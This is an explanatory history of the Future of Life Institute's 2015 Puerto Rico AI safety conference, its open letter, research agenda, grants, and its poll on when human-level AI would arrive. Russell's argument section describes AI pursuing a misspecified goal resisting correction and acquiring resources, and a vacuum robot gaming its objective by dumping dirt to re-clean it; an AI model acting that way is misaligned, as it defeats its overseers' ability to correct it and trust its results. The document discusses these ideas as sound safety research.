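# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 Puerto Rico conference and its poll on when human-level AI would arrive

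## The January 2015 conference: who came and what they discussed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a closed conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people came: university AI researchers, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, economists, lawyers, philosophers, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and many people who already worked on the dangers of AI. FLI also polled the AI researchers attending on when human-level AI would arrive, and writers still cite the result. Most people call the meeting "the Puerto Rico conference". This can be confusing because FLI held a separate meeting on the island in 2019, according to its *Our history*.

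Human-level AI is, roughly, AI that can do any mental task that people can do. Soon after the conference, the physicist Max Tegmark, FLI's president, wrote of machines reaching human-level ability "on all cognitive tasks" in his essay *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015). This leaves much open, such as how fast or cheap the machine has to be.

An intelligence explosion might come next. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, in a passage that Tegmark (2017) quotes in his book *Life 3.0*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat every human at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control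 it. AI safety is research on how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to prevent serious harm from them. It covers both the control problem Good raised and more ordinary versions of it.

### Why FLI called the meeting

FLI had five founders: Tegmark, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark (his wife), the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the statistics student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had become a funder of research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It launched on 24 May 2014 with a panel at MIT. AI was only part of the evening. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, lists synthetic biology, personal genetics and economic disparity alongside autonomous weapons and long-term AI. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) gives the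 mission in equally broad terms, as support for "safeguarding life" and for optimistic visions of the future. (CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, another of Tallinn's foundations.)

In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution...*, Tegmark traces the conference to a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about anything he was not prepared to work on. He had been complaining that people did not take AI safety seriously and that it needed to be more mainstream, so he had to do something about it. He dates the resolution to 1 January 2015, but this must be a mistake, because the guests arrived in San Juan the next day and he credits the same resolution with the founding of FLI. 1 January 2014 would fit.

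In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes the aim as moving the conversation "from worrying to working" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book, *Epilogue Summary & Analyses*). He wanted people to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research they could start at once. FLI's announcements at the time were blander. In *January 2015 Newsletter*, Galef (2015) gave the goal as identifying research directions that would maximise the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls", and did not mention making anything mainstream. The open letter and the list of research priorities that came out of the meeting fit either description.

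Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER and attended the conference, attributed its timing to recent progress in AI. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he wrote that deep learning and other statistical methods had brought quick advances in image recognition, speech and driverless cars after years of very little. He did not think human-level AI was close. He wrote that most experts and surveys put it at least decades away, and that researchers would need that time.

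### Organisers, money and rules

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee. Three were DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who had sold the company to Google a year before. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google had written the standard AI textbook together. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell had co-chaired an earlier panel on long-term AI futures for the AAAI, the field's main scientific society. Francesca Rossi of Padua presided over the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The others were Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London; the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson; and Tegmark, the only member from FLI. An AI researcher who got the invitation would have seen mostly colleagues' names on it.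 Tallinn funded the conference, with support from FLI and CSER.

FLI admitted no press and applied what it called "Chatham House Rules", under which nobody would share anyone's talk or statements without that person's permission. This was stricter than the usual Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they do not identify who said it. The public record is thin as a result. FLI's site has slides for 13 of the 17 talks on the programme, but not for those by Hassabis, Musk and two law professors, Ryan Calo and David Vladeck. Historians have only participants' later accounts of the panel debates that filled much of each session and of the two afternoons of "free play" and small-group discussion on the beach. Tegmark writes in his essay that when someone brought up the charge that people who worry about AI do not understand how computers work, the AI researchers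 laughed hard.

### The programme

There were four overview talks on Saturday morning, one for each theme of the conference. Calo spoke about law and Brynjolfsson about economics. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a machine by reward), discussed how and when people would create human-level AI. Russell spoke about the long-term future.

The longer sessions lasted three hours each, with a few 20-minute talks and then a panel. The first, on Saturday afternoon, was about how to get the economic benefits of AI without too much damage to the labour market. Its speakers were Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford.

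The session "Creating human-level AI: how and when?" took up Sunday morning. The speakers included Hassabis, Dileep George of the AI start-up Vicarious, and Tom Mitchell, who founded Carnegie Mellon's machine-learning department. It covered whether human-level AI would be built at all, when, and by which route, such as engineering or whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software). The organisers left all questions about such machines' goals and the consequences of building them until four in the afternoon, so researchers could discuss dates in the morning without taking a position on danger.

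Participants discussed the danger in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Selman, Tallinn and Musk took part, along with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2014. The panel included Legg, Shanahan, Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, had written in 1993 that superhuman AI would end "the human era". Yudkowsky was from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had spent years working on how to control superhuman AI. The panelists discussed, among other things, whether people could contain such a machine and whether a "friendly" one was possible.

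Monday's session on law and ethics returned to existing and near-term technology. If self-driving cars halved the 32,000 yearly traffic deaths in the United States, the organisers wrote, carmakers would get 16,000 lawsuits and no thanks. The speakers were Vladeck, a former consumer-protection chief at the Federal Trade Commission, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, and Heather Roff, who studied the ethics of autonomous weapons. Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, sat on the panel. At least half of the conference's scheduled time went to work, liability and other near-term matters, and only one long session was about machines more intelligent than people.

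### Russell's argument

Russell's slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, contain the fullest surviving case for taking that last possibility seriously. He began by saying that AI researchers want to build intelligent systems, the more intelligent the better, and believe they can succeed. Progress was speeding up, he said, and companies race because each small improvement is worth billions once a product such as speech recognition becomes usable. He then asked what happens if they succeed, and quoted Good on the last invention. The slide omits Good's condition that the machine be docile, which was the subject of most of the talk.

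He began by correcting several misconceptions. Machines get good at narrow tasks first and gain general ability later, rather than having an IQ that climbs steadily past ours. A machine needs only an internet connection to be dangerous, not an army of robots. It can also cause harm without malice, by making competent decisions in pursuit of the wrong goal.

The core of the argument has two steps. First, people give a machine an objective (his examples included "cure cancer" and "make paper clips") that omits some of what they care about. The best plan for that objective will often push the omitted things to extreme values, because the objective doesn't constrain them. King Midas's wish, which was granted exactly as he stated it, had the same flaw. Second, a machine is more likely to reach its goal if it continues to exist, keeps that goal intact, and acquires money, computing power and materials.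 A machine with a slightly wrong goal therefore has reasons to resist correction and to compete with people for resources.

In his slides, Russell asserts the second step for *any* goal, which is too strong. A machine whose goal is to shut itself down at noon gains nothing from surviving past noon. But the step is hard to dispute for open-ended goals such as calculating pi, and people mostly want machines for open-ended goals.

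He proposed "provably beneficial" AI and acknowledged that little of it existed. A system cannot be completely sealed off from the world if anyone is to use it. Limiting it to answering questions may not help either, if it has to direct its own computations to give good answers. A superintelligent verifier could check each new design before release, but checking may be no easier than making the decisions being checked. He gave more attention to value alignment through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches how people behave and infers the reward they seem to be pursuing. In a cooperative version, the machine starts out unsure what people want and treats the problem as a game whose stable outcomes are the ones best for them. If it is also averse to risk, its uncertainty makes it cautious. The obvious difficulty is that people are inconsistent, weak-willed and disagree with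 one another. In the approach's favour, he cited the vast record of human behaviour to learn from and the fact that even fairly stupid machines in people's homes will need some value alignment.

The talk ended with replies to three objections. He answered "it'll never happen" with the example of Lord Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is selective, since confident predictions that a breakthrough was near have also failed. He answered the claim that nobody can control research with an example from biology, where scientists at Asilomar in 1975 restricted their own experiments on recombinant DNA. He answered the charge of Luddism by saying that he wanted AI research to continue, with safety as much a part of it as containment is of fusion research.

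The slides give no date for any of this. Russell granted that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent, and claimed only a "non-negligible possibility in the medium term". He imagined an alien civilisation e-mailing humanity that it would land in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sending back an out-of-office reply. Still, his case for starting now rests on that medium-term possibility, and a poll of AI researchers offers some evidence about it.

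### The people in the room

MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes the conference guests as leading academics, industry research groups and organisations that study long-term risk. The participant list in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) has 77 short biographies, which the table uses to give an approximate count. It puts each person in one group, based on the main work in their biography and, where that is vague, on the programme as well.

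| Group | People | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers in AI and computer science, graduate students included | 18 | Mitchell, Rossi, Russell, Selman, Sutton |
| Researchers and founders at AI companies | 11 | George, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman |
| People at organisations working on AI risk or existential risk, and their funders | 19 | Bostrom, Krakovna, Tallinn, Tegmark, Yudkowsky |
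| Economists and business researchers | 5 | Brynjolfsson, Manyika, McAfee |
| Other philosophers and ethicists | 5 | Greene, Roff |
| Lawyers | 3 | Calo, Vladeck, Walker |
| Everyone else (investors, other scientists, Google policy staff) | 16 | Musk, Vinge |

The numbers are rough. FLI's group photograph names 79 people, including seven who are not on the list, such as the writer Sam Harris. Another five people are on the list but not in the photograph, for a total of 84. Norvig and Horvitz appear in neither, so they probably helped plan the meeting but did not attend. The groups also overlap. Nicholas Hay, one of Russell's doctoral students, counts as a university researcher in the table, but his biography describes work on machines that learn to share human values. Richard Mallah counts under industry but was also a member of FLI.

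Even so, about a quarter of the people on the list came from existential-risk organisations, which accounted for a far smaller share of the people who worked on AI. Eleven people worked for Google or DeepMind, and no biography lists a current job at Microsoft, Facebook or IBM. Ilya Sutskever, a deep learning researcher at Google, attended, but the field's three best-known figures, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, are not on the list.

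The number of "AI researchers" among the attendees matters for the poll, and it depends on how the term is defined. The first two rows of the table add up to 29. Without the four graduate students, and without two company founders whose biographies mention no research, the number falls to 23. Including the six people at risk organisations who did technical or mathematical work on AI raises it from 29 to 35. Those six had thought about the arrival of human-level AI more than almost anyone else there.

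## Whether the conference made AI safety a mainstream subject

The claim that the Puerto Rico conference brought AI safety into the mainstream comes mainly from Tegmark, in the first chapter and the epilogue of *Life 3.0*. About thirty students, professors and other thinkers had met at his house on 15 March 2014 and broadly agreed that FLI's first major goal should be to make AI-safety research mainstream. At the time, he writes, AI researchers often dismissed talk of risk as Luddite scaremongering, and many of the worried researchers he knew kept quiet for fear of looking alarmist.

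In the first chapter, Tegmark writes that the movement "had started going mainstream". In the epilogue he describes four steps, beginning with the conference, but does not call it a turning point. Researchers there grew comfortable with the subject once they saw how many of their peers were interested. An open letter followed, then a grant programme, and then two years in which researchers wrote scores of technical papers on AI safety and ran dozens of workshops, mostly at ordinary AI conferences. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, joked in 2017 that once the meetings got boring, he knew FLI had established a research field.

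A subject can be called mainstream because researchers can raise it without embarrassment or because many of them work on it. A good meeting might make researchers comfortable raising a subject in four days, but getting many of them to work on it takes years and funding.

### The open letter

FLI passed the letter around at the conference and put it online about a week later. In four paragraphs, the signers call for more research on making increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial" and point to a longer document with examples. People could sign without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe or that human-level AI was coming. Tegmark notes that the most alarmist word in the letter was "pitfalls", but some newspapers still illustrated the story with murderous robots.

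More than 150 people signed the open letter at first, among them Stephen Hawking, Musk, Russell, Norvig and the founders of DeepMind. The total later passed 8,000. Volunteers in Boston and India checked the names in shifts and removed entries such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet". Since people outside AI could also sign, the total does not show how many AI researchers agreed. The signatures of well-known researchers are better evidence of agreement within the field, because those researchers had reputations to lose.

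Tegmark summarizes the letter as a call to redefine the goal of AI from undirected intelligence to beneficial intelligence. His summary is stronger than the letter itself, which calls for research on AI's benefits as well as its capabilities. He also concedes that the Puerto Rico guests could never have adopted the principles that attendees endorsed at FLI's next conference, held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Those principles mention existential risk and AI systems that improve themselves.

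FLI made a bolder claim at the end of the year in *2015*, the review of its first full year. Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that "essentially everyone" had signed the letter by the end of it. This isn't a before-and-after comparison, because the first claim is about AI researchers in general and the second is about the conference's 80 or so guests. About a quarter of those guests came from organisations that already worked on existential risk, and they needed no persuading.

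In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the staff of GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, were unsure whether the signers meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI, which was only one of many topics in the longer document. GiveWell thought such support would be a reason to take the problem more seriously. It was also concerned that the signers might not have engaged with the question, because then the people best placed to examine the danger might not be examining it. This reasoning is a little too convenient, since both readings lead to the same conclusion. The second reading supports looking harder at the risk, but it is not evidence that experts thought the risk was real.

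### The research priorities

The longer document became a paper in the AAAI's *AI Magazine*. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) thanks the conference guests for their input. Conn calls it the key product of the meeting, but most of the work was done earlier. During 2014, FLI collected research ideas from around the world, and Russell and a few volunteers condensed them into a draft for the guests to improve. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's group at Oxford, also lists itself as an organiser of the conference and an author of the agenda.

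The short-term priorities come first. In economics, they include forecasting which jobs machines will take over and finding policies to help the people who lose them. Under law and ethics, Russell and colleagues ask who should be liable when a driverless car crashes, whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and what happens to privacy when machines can interpret surveillance footage. The computer science has four headings:

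- Verification is proving that a system has certain formal properties.
- Validity is making sure that a system with those properties does not also behave in ways nobody wants.
- Security is stopping unauthorised people from manipulating it.
- Control is keeping meaningful human control once it is running.

The most useful idea in the paper is the difference between verification and validity. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can still do harm because φ is false or ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean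 floor. A proof cannot detect this kind of mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

Russell made the same point with King Midas in his talk, but an engineer who has never thought about superintelligence would recognise it from ordinary software.

The long-term priorities are for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification gets harder if a system can rewrite itself many times, because someone then has to show that each new version is still safe. The natural approach is for the system to prove that its successor reasons correctly, but Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system cannot do this in the obvious way for a system much like itself. MIRI's research, which relied heavily on formal logic, was of this kind. Including it on the same list as lawsuits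 over driverless cars probably helped to make it respectable. It also makes the signatures hard to interpret, because a researcher could support the list for its questions about driverless cars.

Russell and colleagues justify the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance. People insure a house against fire without thinking a fire is likely, so the chance of human-level AI only has to be more than negligible to justify a modest investment. An important difference is that a homeowner knows the policy will pay, while in 2015 it was much less clear that research done then would help with machines of unknown design several decades later. A sceptic could therefore accept the probability and still doubt the research.

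### Musk's donation and the grants

Musk had tweeted in August 2014 that people should read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. After Tegmark contacted him, Musk agreed to come to the conference and perhaps to fund a research programme. On 27 December he nearly backed out, worried that a safety programme would create a false sense of security and let reckless researchers press ahead while merely talking about safety. Tegmark argued by phone that making the subject mainstream would bring huge benefits. Afterwards Musk sent an e-mail offering $5 million over three years and suggesting it might become $10 million.

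Elon Musk offered the money a week before the guests met. On the evening of 4 January he told them he would make a large donation, but he did not name the sum because SpaceX was about to launch a rocket and did not want the publicity. The amount, $10 million, became public on 15 January.

A week later FLI opened a website for applications. Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million in total. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million in the first round, according to Conn. About one team in eight succeeded, with an average grant of roughly $190,000 for up to three years.

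The grants were small by the AI industry's standards, but the AI safety field was tiny. GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Spread over three years, the grants came to slightly more per year than those two budgets combined.

The number of applications is weaker evidence that researchers had changed their minds about AI safety. Researchers apply for funding when it is available, and the call for proposals also covered labour economics, law, privacy and summer schools. An economist who studied automation could apply without any interest in human-level AI. GiveWell's staff called the agenda "very broad" and open to several interpretations.

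Some of the grant money came from the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), which GiveWell helped to run. Its staff had been discussing the risks of AI informally for several years, and they wanted to know why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. When they heard about the conference, they paused their investigation, though they kept up with major new publications such as Bostrom's book. They attended and then studied the letter and the research priorities. Open Philanthropy then added to Musk's donation so FLI could make more grants. It later became one of the largest funders of AI safety research.

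This is good evidence that the conference mattered to at least one important funder, but it is not conclusive. The funder's staff already thought the topic worth investigating because the stakes were high and few philanthropists were paying attention to it. They might well have reached the same decision later without the conference.

Tegmark also counts later donations and new institutions as part of the growth that followed, including OpenAI, which Musk and other entrepreneurs launched in December 2015 with a commitment of a billion dollars. But OpenAI set out to build advanced AI as well as to make it safe, so most of that billion should not be counted as funding for safety research. OpenAI is also an awkward example given the worry Musk had raised on the phone.

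### The sceptics of 2015

Some prominent researchers thought this attention to AI safety was a mistake. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He told Tegmark that the worry could do harm by distracting people and slowing AI progress. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, said he was 100% sure human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, and confirmed the figure when Tegmark asked whether he meant 99%.

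Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, signed the letter despite objecting to press coverage that dwelt on the alleged risks and disparaged the field. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had argued on Edge.org in November 2014 that the fear of AI was a kind of religious myth that hid how much AI systems depended on the unpaid work of the people whose data they used.

Another kind of disagreement at the conference involved Sutton, who did not doubt that human-level AI would come. Tegmark describes him as passionately defending the view that digital life is the natural next step in evolution and that people should let it be free.

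Tegmark replies that he and Ng disagree more about when human-level AI will arrive than about how dangerous it could be. Ng expected it to take longer, so he gave priority to nearer problems. Someone who thinks the safety problems may take decades to solve will want to start early, even if human-level AI is decades away. This seems right, but it does not answer Ng's other point, that there may be little useful work to do before anyone knows what the machines will look like. The best reply to that is the vacuum cleaner example, since badly specified goals already cause trouble in simple systems, where researchers can study them.

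GiveWell recommended the Edge.org discussion as a fair sample of the case against worrying about AI, but found it largely unconvincing. Its staff agreed with Russell that many critics attacked the idea of conscious machines with hostile feelings rather than his argument about badly chosen objectives.

The same overview contains better objections than most of the sceptics offered. One is that people could lose control only of a system that reasoned about many domains and acted on its own, by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing the one that scored best. Narrower tools, such as a program that reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, might come first and change the world so much that the danger took a different form. Progress from below human level to above it might be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of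 thousands of players to beating everyone. GiveWell's staff still favoured preparing, because the risk was plausible and the stakes were very large.

FLI preferred to stress how much the two sides agreed. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) quoted a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that sceptics and "believers" both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic or ban AI research. *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday* (Galef, 2015) reported that Horvitz had similarly said on American radio in April that the supposed disagreements were overblown.

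They were half right. The two sides agreed on a first step, but it was a small one. They still disagreed widely about when human-level AI will arrive, which largely determines how many people should work on AI safety and how soon. Alexander had also limited his review to eminent researchers who had made several strong public statements, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI researcher thought.

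### What had already changed

In his conference talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman returned to the AAAI panel he had led with Horvitz in 2008–09. The panel generally felt that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside the field, were too alarmist. Five years later, he said, the mood had shifted among "a good fraction of AI researchers", and progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

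Selman was describing a change that had happened before the conference, so it is not evidence of the conference's influence. He put it down mainly to machine perception, which had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for planning, search and reasoning assuming that something else would describe the machine's surroundings to it, but nothing could. He said that Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, drove around "blind". Once machines could see and hear a little, all those older methods became useful. He also credited faster computers, much more data, and commercial investment on a scale new to the field.

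Selman said that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching but that they had reached no consensus on how to respond. The biologists who restricted their own experiments in 1975 had faced an immediate danger to themselves and the public, and physical containment dealt with much of it. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but they could hardly ban face recognition or the technology in driverless cars. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs to monitor them. The open letter called for such research, so the meeting may have helped produce some agreement on this point.

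Much of the public argument also came before the conference. In the spring of 2014, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published an article on the dangers of AI in the *Huffington Post*, after the *New York Times* and other newspapers had turned it down. Tegmark credits it with starting a wave of media coverage that lasted all year. Bostrom published his book that year, and Musk issued his warnings. In December, Hawking said that AI "could spell the end of the human race", a remark quoted in Physics Today's *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*. FLI contributed to the article, so it deserves some credit for the public attention in 2014 as well, but its conference does not.

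FLI was not the only group organising the field. In December 2014, Stanford University announced a hundred-year study of AI's effects, and the AAAI had a committee on the ethics and impact of AI. Russell and colleagues mention both, and call their paper a "natural continuation" of the 2008–09 panel and similar efforts.

The strongest argument for the conference's influence is that it brought private worries into the open. If researchers kept quiet because they expected their colleagues to scoff, many could have been worried without knowing that others were too. Better machine perception explains why more of them took human-level AI seriously by 2015, but not why so many well-known people signed one letter that January or why a grant programme was open to applicants that month. A closed meeting with a respected committee and a mild letter was a good way to get those signatures. FLI probably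 made attitudes change sooner and gave the change a focus, but some change was coming anyway.

Almost all the testimony that the conference made AI safety mainstream comes from people with a stake in that claim. Tegmark, Conn, Krakovna and Galef all wrote as members of FLI, Selman helped to organise the meeting, and GiveWell's staff were guests whose project then funded the grants. The main outside judgment from the time is a *Washington Post* article of late December 2015 which, by Conn's account, named 2015 as the year the movement went mainstream. That judgment covers the whole year, including July, when more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, LeCun and Horvitz among them, signed a separate FLI letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

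The guest list had changed a good deal by the Asilomar conference in January 2017. LeCun, Bengio and Ng came, along with people from Facebook, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Baidu. Some of this must be due to FLI's work since Puerto Rico. But DeepMind's AlphaGo had also beaten one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, which gave AI researchers another reason to think about where their field was going.

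## The poll: what was asked, what was reported and what is missing

The poll is much less well documented than the open letter or the grants. Tegmark gives it one sentence in *Life 3.0*, just after mentioning surveys that ask AI researchers how many years from now they expect human-level AI "with at least 50% probability". He writes that in one such poll of the AI researchers in Puerto Rico, "the average (median) answer was by the year 2055", though some guessed hundreds of years or more. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order.

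The Future of Life Institute's undated web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* contains almost the same passage but gives the median as 2045.

FLI also published an introduction to AI risk, which Pressenza, an international news agency, reposted. Most AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to the introduction, which gives no median. The introduction is undated too, but it mentions "open letters" in the plural, so FLI probably wrote it after its second letter, in July 2015.

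Neither FLI nor Tegmark seems to have corrected or explained the difference between 2045 and 2055, and the dates of the texts do little to show which figure came first. The book came out in 2017. The web page's reading list includes a literature review from 2018, so somebody edited the page in 2018 or later, but the sentence about the poll could be older than the book. The page and the book both contain the first-person remark "I sympathize with Rodney Brooks", so Tegmark probably wrote both versions.

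The simplest explanation is a typing error, since 2045 and 2055 differ by one digit. Another is that somebody counted the same answers in two ways, for example by including more or fewer people as AI researchers. If people answered in years from 2015, as Tegmark's wording suggests, the medians would be 30 and 40 years. People often give round numbers, so neither looks wrong.

The statement about 2060 is consistent with both medians. It is only slight evidence for 2055, because a writer who knew that the median was 2045 could have made the more striking claim that most researchers expected human-level AI before 2050. Anyone who cites the poll should give both figures.

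Retellings have distorted the result further. Shortform, a company that sells book summaries, begins an article by saying that Tegmark thinks superintelligence "likely won't be developed until 2055". But the poll asked about human-level AI, and the answers were other people's, not Tegmark's. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of existing by 2055. Shortform describes the poll more accurately later in the article.

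### What nobody has published

Tegmark's chapter has endnotes for the open letter and a *Daily Mail* headline, but none for the poll. The obvious place to look for details of it is *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of surveys about human-level AI. AI Impacts, a project led by the researcher Katja Grace, put the catalogue online five days after the conference ended. It gives the number of respondents and the wording of the question for most surveys, and the response rate for many.

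The AI Impacts page lists 20 surveys in its January 2024 version and twelve in an older one, and neither list includes the Puerto Rico poll. Grace knew about the conference, having attended it. The page also includes informal polls, such as one in which the economist Robin Hanson, who was also in Puerto Rico, asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come. Perhaps the Puerto Rico results never circulated in a form that anyone could catalogue.

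Several details are missing, and each could change what the median means.

**The question.** Tegmark's phrase "such a poll" implies that each researcher gave a 50% year, meaning the year by which they thought human-level AI was as likely as not to exist. But he does not quote the question. If it was "When will we have human-level AI?", one person might have given the year they thought most likely and another a year by which they felt fairly sure. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear how people interpret a question like that.

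*Life 3.0* defines human-level AI in its glossary as the ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans. No evidence connects this definition to the poll, which took place two years before the book came out. A researcher who pictured a machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical worker would probably have given an earlier date than one who pictured a machine that could match the best human experts at every task.

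**The number of respondents.** The participant list suggests between 23 and 35 AI researchers, depending on who counts as one, and some of them may not have answered. If 29 did, the median is the 15th answer, counting from the earliest. If the pollster also included the six technical people from risk organisations, and all six expected human-level AI earlier than the median, the new median would be the 12th of the original 29 answers. In a group this small, a move of three places could leave the result unchanged or shift it by ten years.

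Tegmark mentions only the latest answers and does not say how many people gave them. There is no figure for the earliest answer or for the share of researchers who expected human-level AI within, say, 15 years.

When respondents answer "never", a pollster can count that as later than every date or drop it because it isn't a year. In a poll at AI@50, a 2006 conference, 41% of respondents said that computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*. If a pollster dropped that many people, the reported median would be the answer about 30% of the way through the full list, ordered from earliest to latest, instead of halfway. Some of the Puerto Rico researchers guessed "hundreds of years or more", and it is unclear whether "or more" includes "never".

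It would also help to know when the poll took place and whether people answered in private. On Saturday a famous researcher showed participants his predicted dates for human-level AI, and they spent Sunday morning discussing when it would arrive. A show of hands afterwards would partly measure how far they had persuaded one another.

### How easily the median moves

Suppose that nine researchers gave these answers, all of them invented:

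2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2055, 2060, 2075, 2150, 2300

The median is the fifth of the nine answers, 2055. The mean is much later, about 2088, because of the two latest answers. Surveys of this kind usually report medians because someone who answers 2300 has no more effect on the median than someone who answers 2100.

Leaving out the two latest answers lowers the mean by almost 40 years, to about 2049. The median moves only one place, to the fourth of the seven remaining answers, but this lowers it by ten years, to 2045. The result would be the same if the last two people had said "never" and the pollster had dropped them. In both versions most of the answers fall before 2060, so all three published statements could be true of the same nine people.

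These numbers show how easily the median of a small poll can change. They are not evidence of what happened in San Juan, where a typing error is at least as likely an explanation.

### Sutton's forecast

The conference slides contain one full personal forecast. Sutton, in *Creating Human-level AI*, gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it would never happen, which leaves 40% for a date after 2040. He called this an educated guess and added, "No one knows of course". If he took part in the poll, he presumably answered 2040, which would not have shown the 25% chance he gave to 2030 or earlier, or the 10% chance he gave to never.

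Sutton's 10% mainly reflects the risk that humanity will destroy itself first, and has little to do with technical difficulty. He said human-level AI is possible because, if people are biological machines, someone will eventually work out how they function, and engineers can then improve on evolution with better materials and faster trials. When it came to whether this will actually happen, he said "very probably, say 90%". He thought the economic incentives were too strong, and there were too many independent actors, for anyone to forbid it successfully.

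The wording of a poll question therefore matters even for someone with a clear opinion. Respondents to some surveys must assume that no global catastrophe halts progress. If all of Sutton's 10% stood for catastrophe, that assumption would remove it and scale the other 90% up to 100%. His 50% year would then be the year by which he had originally given a 45% chance, which is 2038 if his probability rises evenly between 2030 and 2040. The shift is only two years for Sutton, but it would be much larger for someone who thought catastrophe likely.

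Sutton also used an unusual definition, in which human-level AI would come when people understood the principles of intelligence well enough to design beings as intelligent as themselves. If a machine matched people at every task but its makers did not understand why it worked, it would fit the definition in Tegmark's book better than Sutton's. Sutton also described intelligence as a matter of degree, so any single arrival date depends partly on where someone draws the line.

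He did not derive his dates from a formula, but the next slide showed the trend he considered most important: the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months. At that rate, starting from 2015, the same money would buy about 1,000 times as much by 2030 and about 100,000 times as much by 2040.

More computing helps only if AI methods can use it, and he argued from history that they can. Researchers in chess, language and vision had expected human ideas to be the key, he said, but each time large-scale search or learning from large amounts of data had turned out to matter more. This is a good reason to expect progress to continue as computing gets cheaper. It does not show how much computing is enough, so it supports the direction of his forecast better than the particular years.

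### Who was asked

The researchers polled in Puerto Rico had been invited to a meeting about the future of AI, so they were not a random sample of the field. The results may therefore have been distorted by a selection effect, which occurs when the people who answer a poll differ from the group they are supposed to represent.

Most of the obvious biases would make the median too early. Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has less reason to spend four days discussing it. AI Impacts gives two more reasons to expect early dates from people trying to build such systems, as the founders of DeepMind were. Optimists are more likely to choose that work, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Two of the best-known sceptics, Ng and Brooks, do not appear in the group photograph.

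There were also effects in the other direction. FLI wanted mainstream researchers to attend and expected them to be hard to persuade. Tegmark writes that it chose a beach resort in January, made the conference free and gave it the least alarming title it could think of. A researcher with no strong interest in human-level AI might well have come for the other guests and the beach. If the organisers also invited doubters to ensure a good debate, the guests could have been more sceptical than their field.

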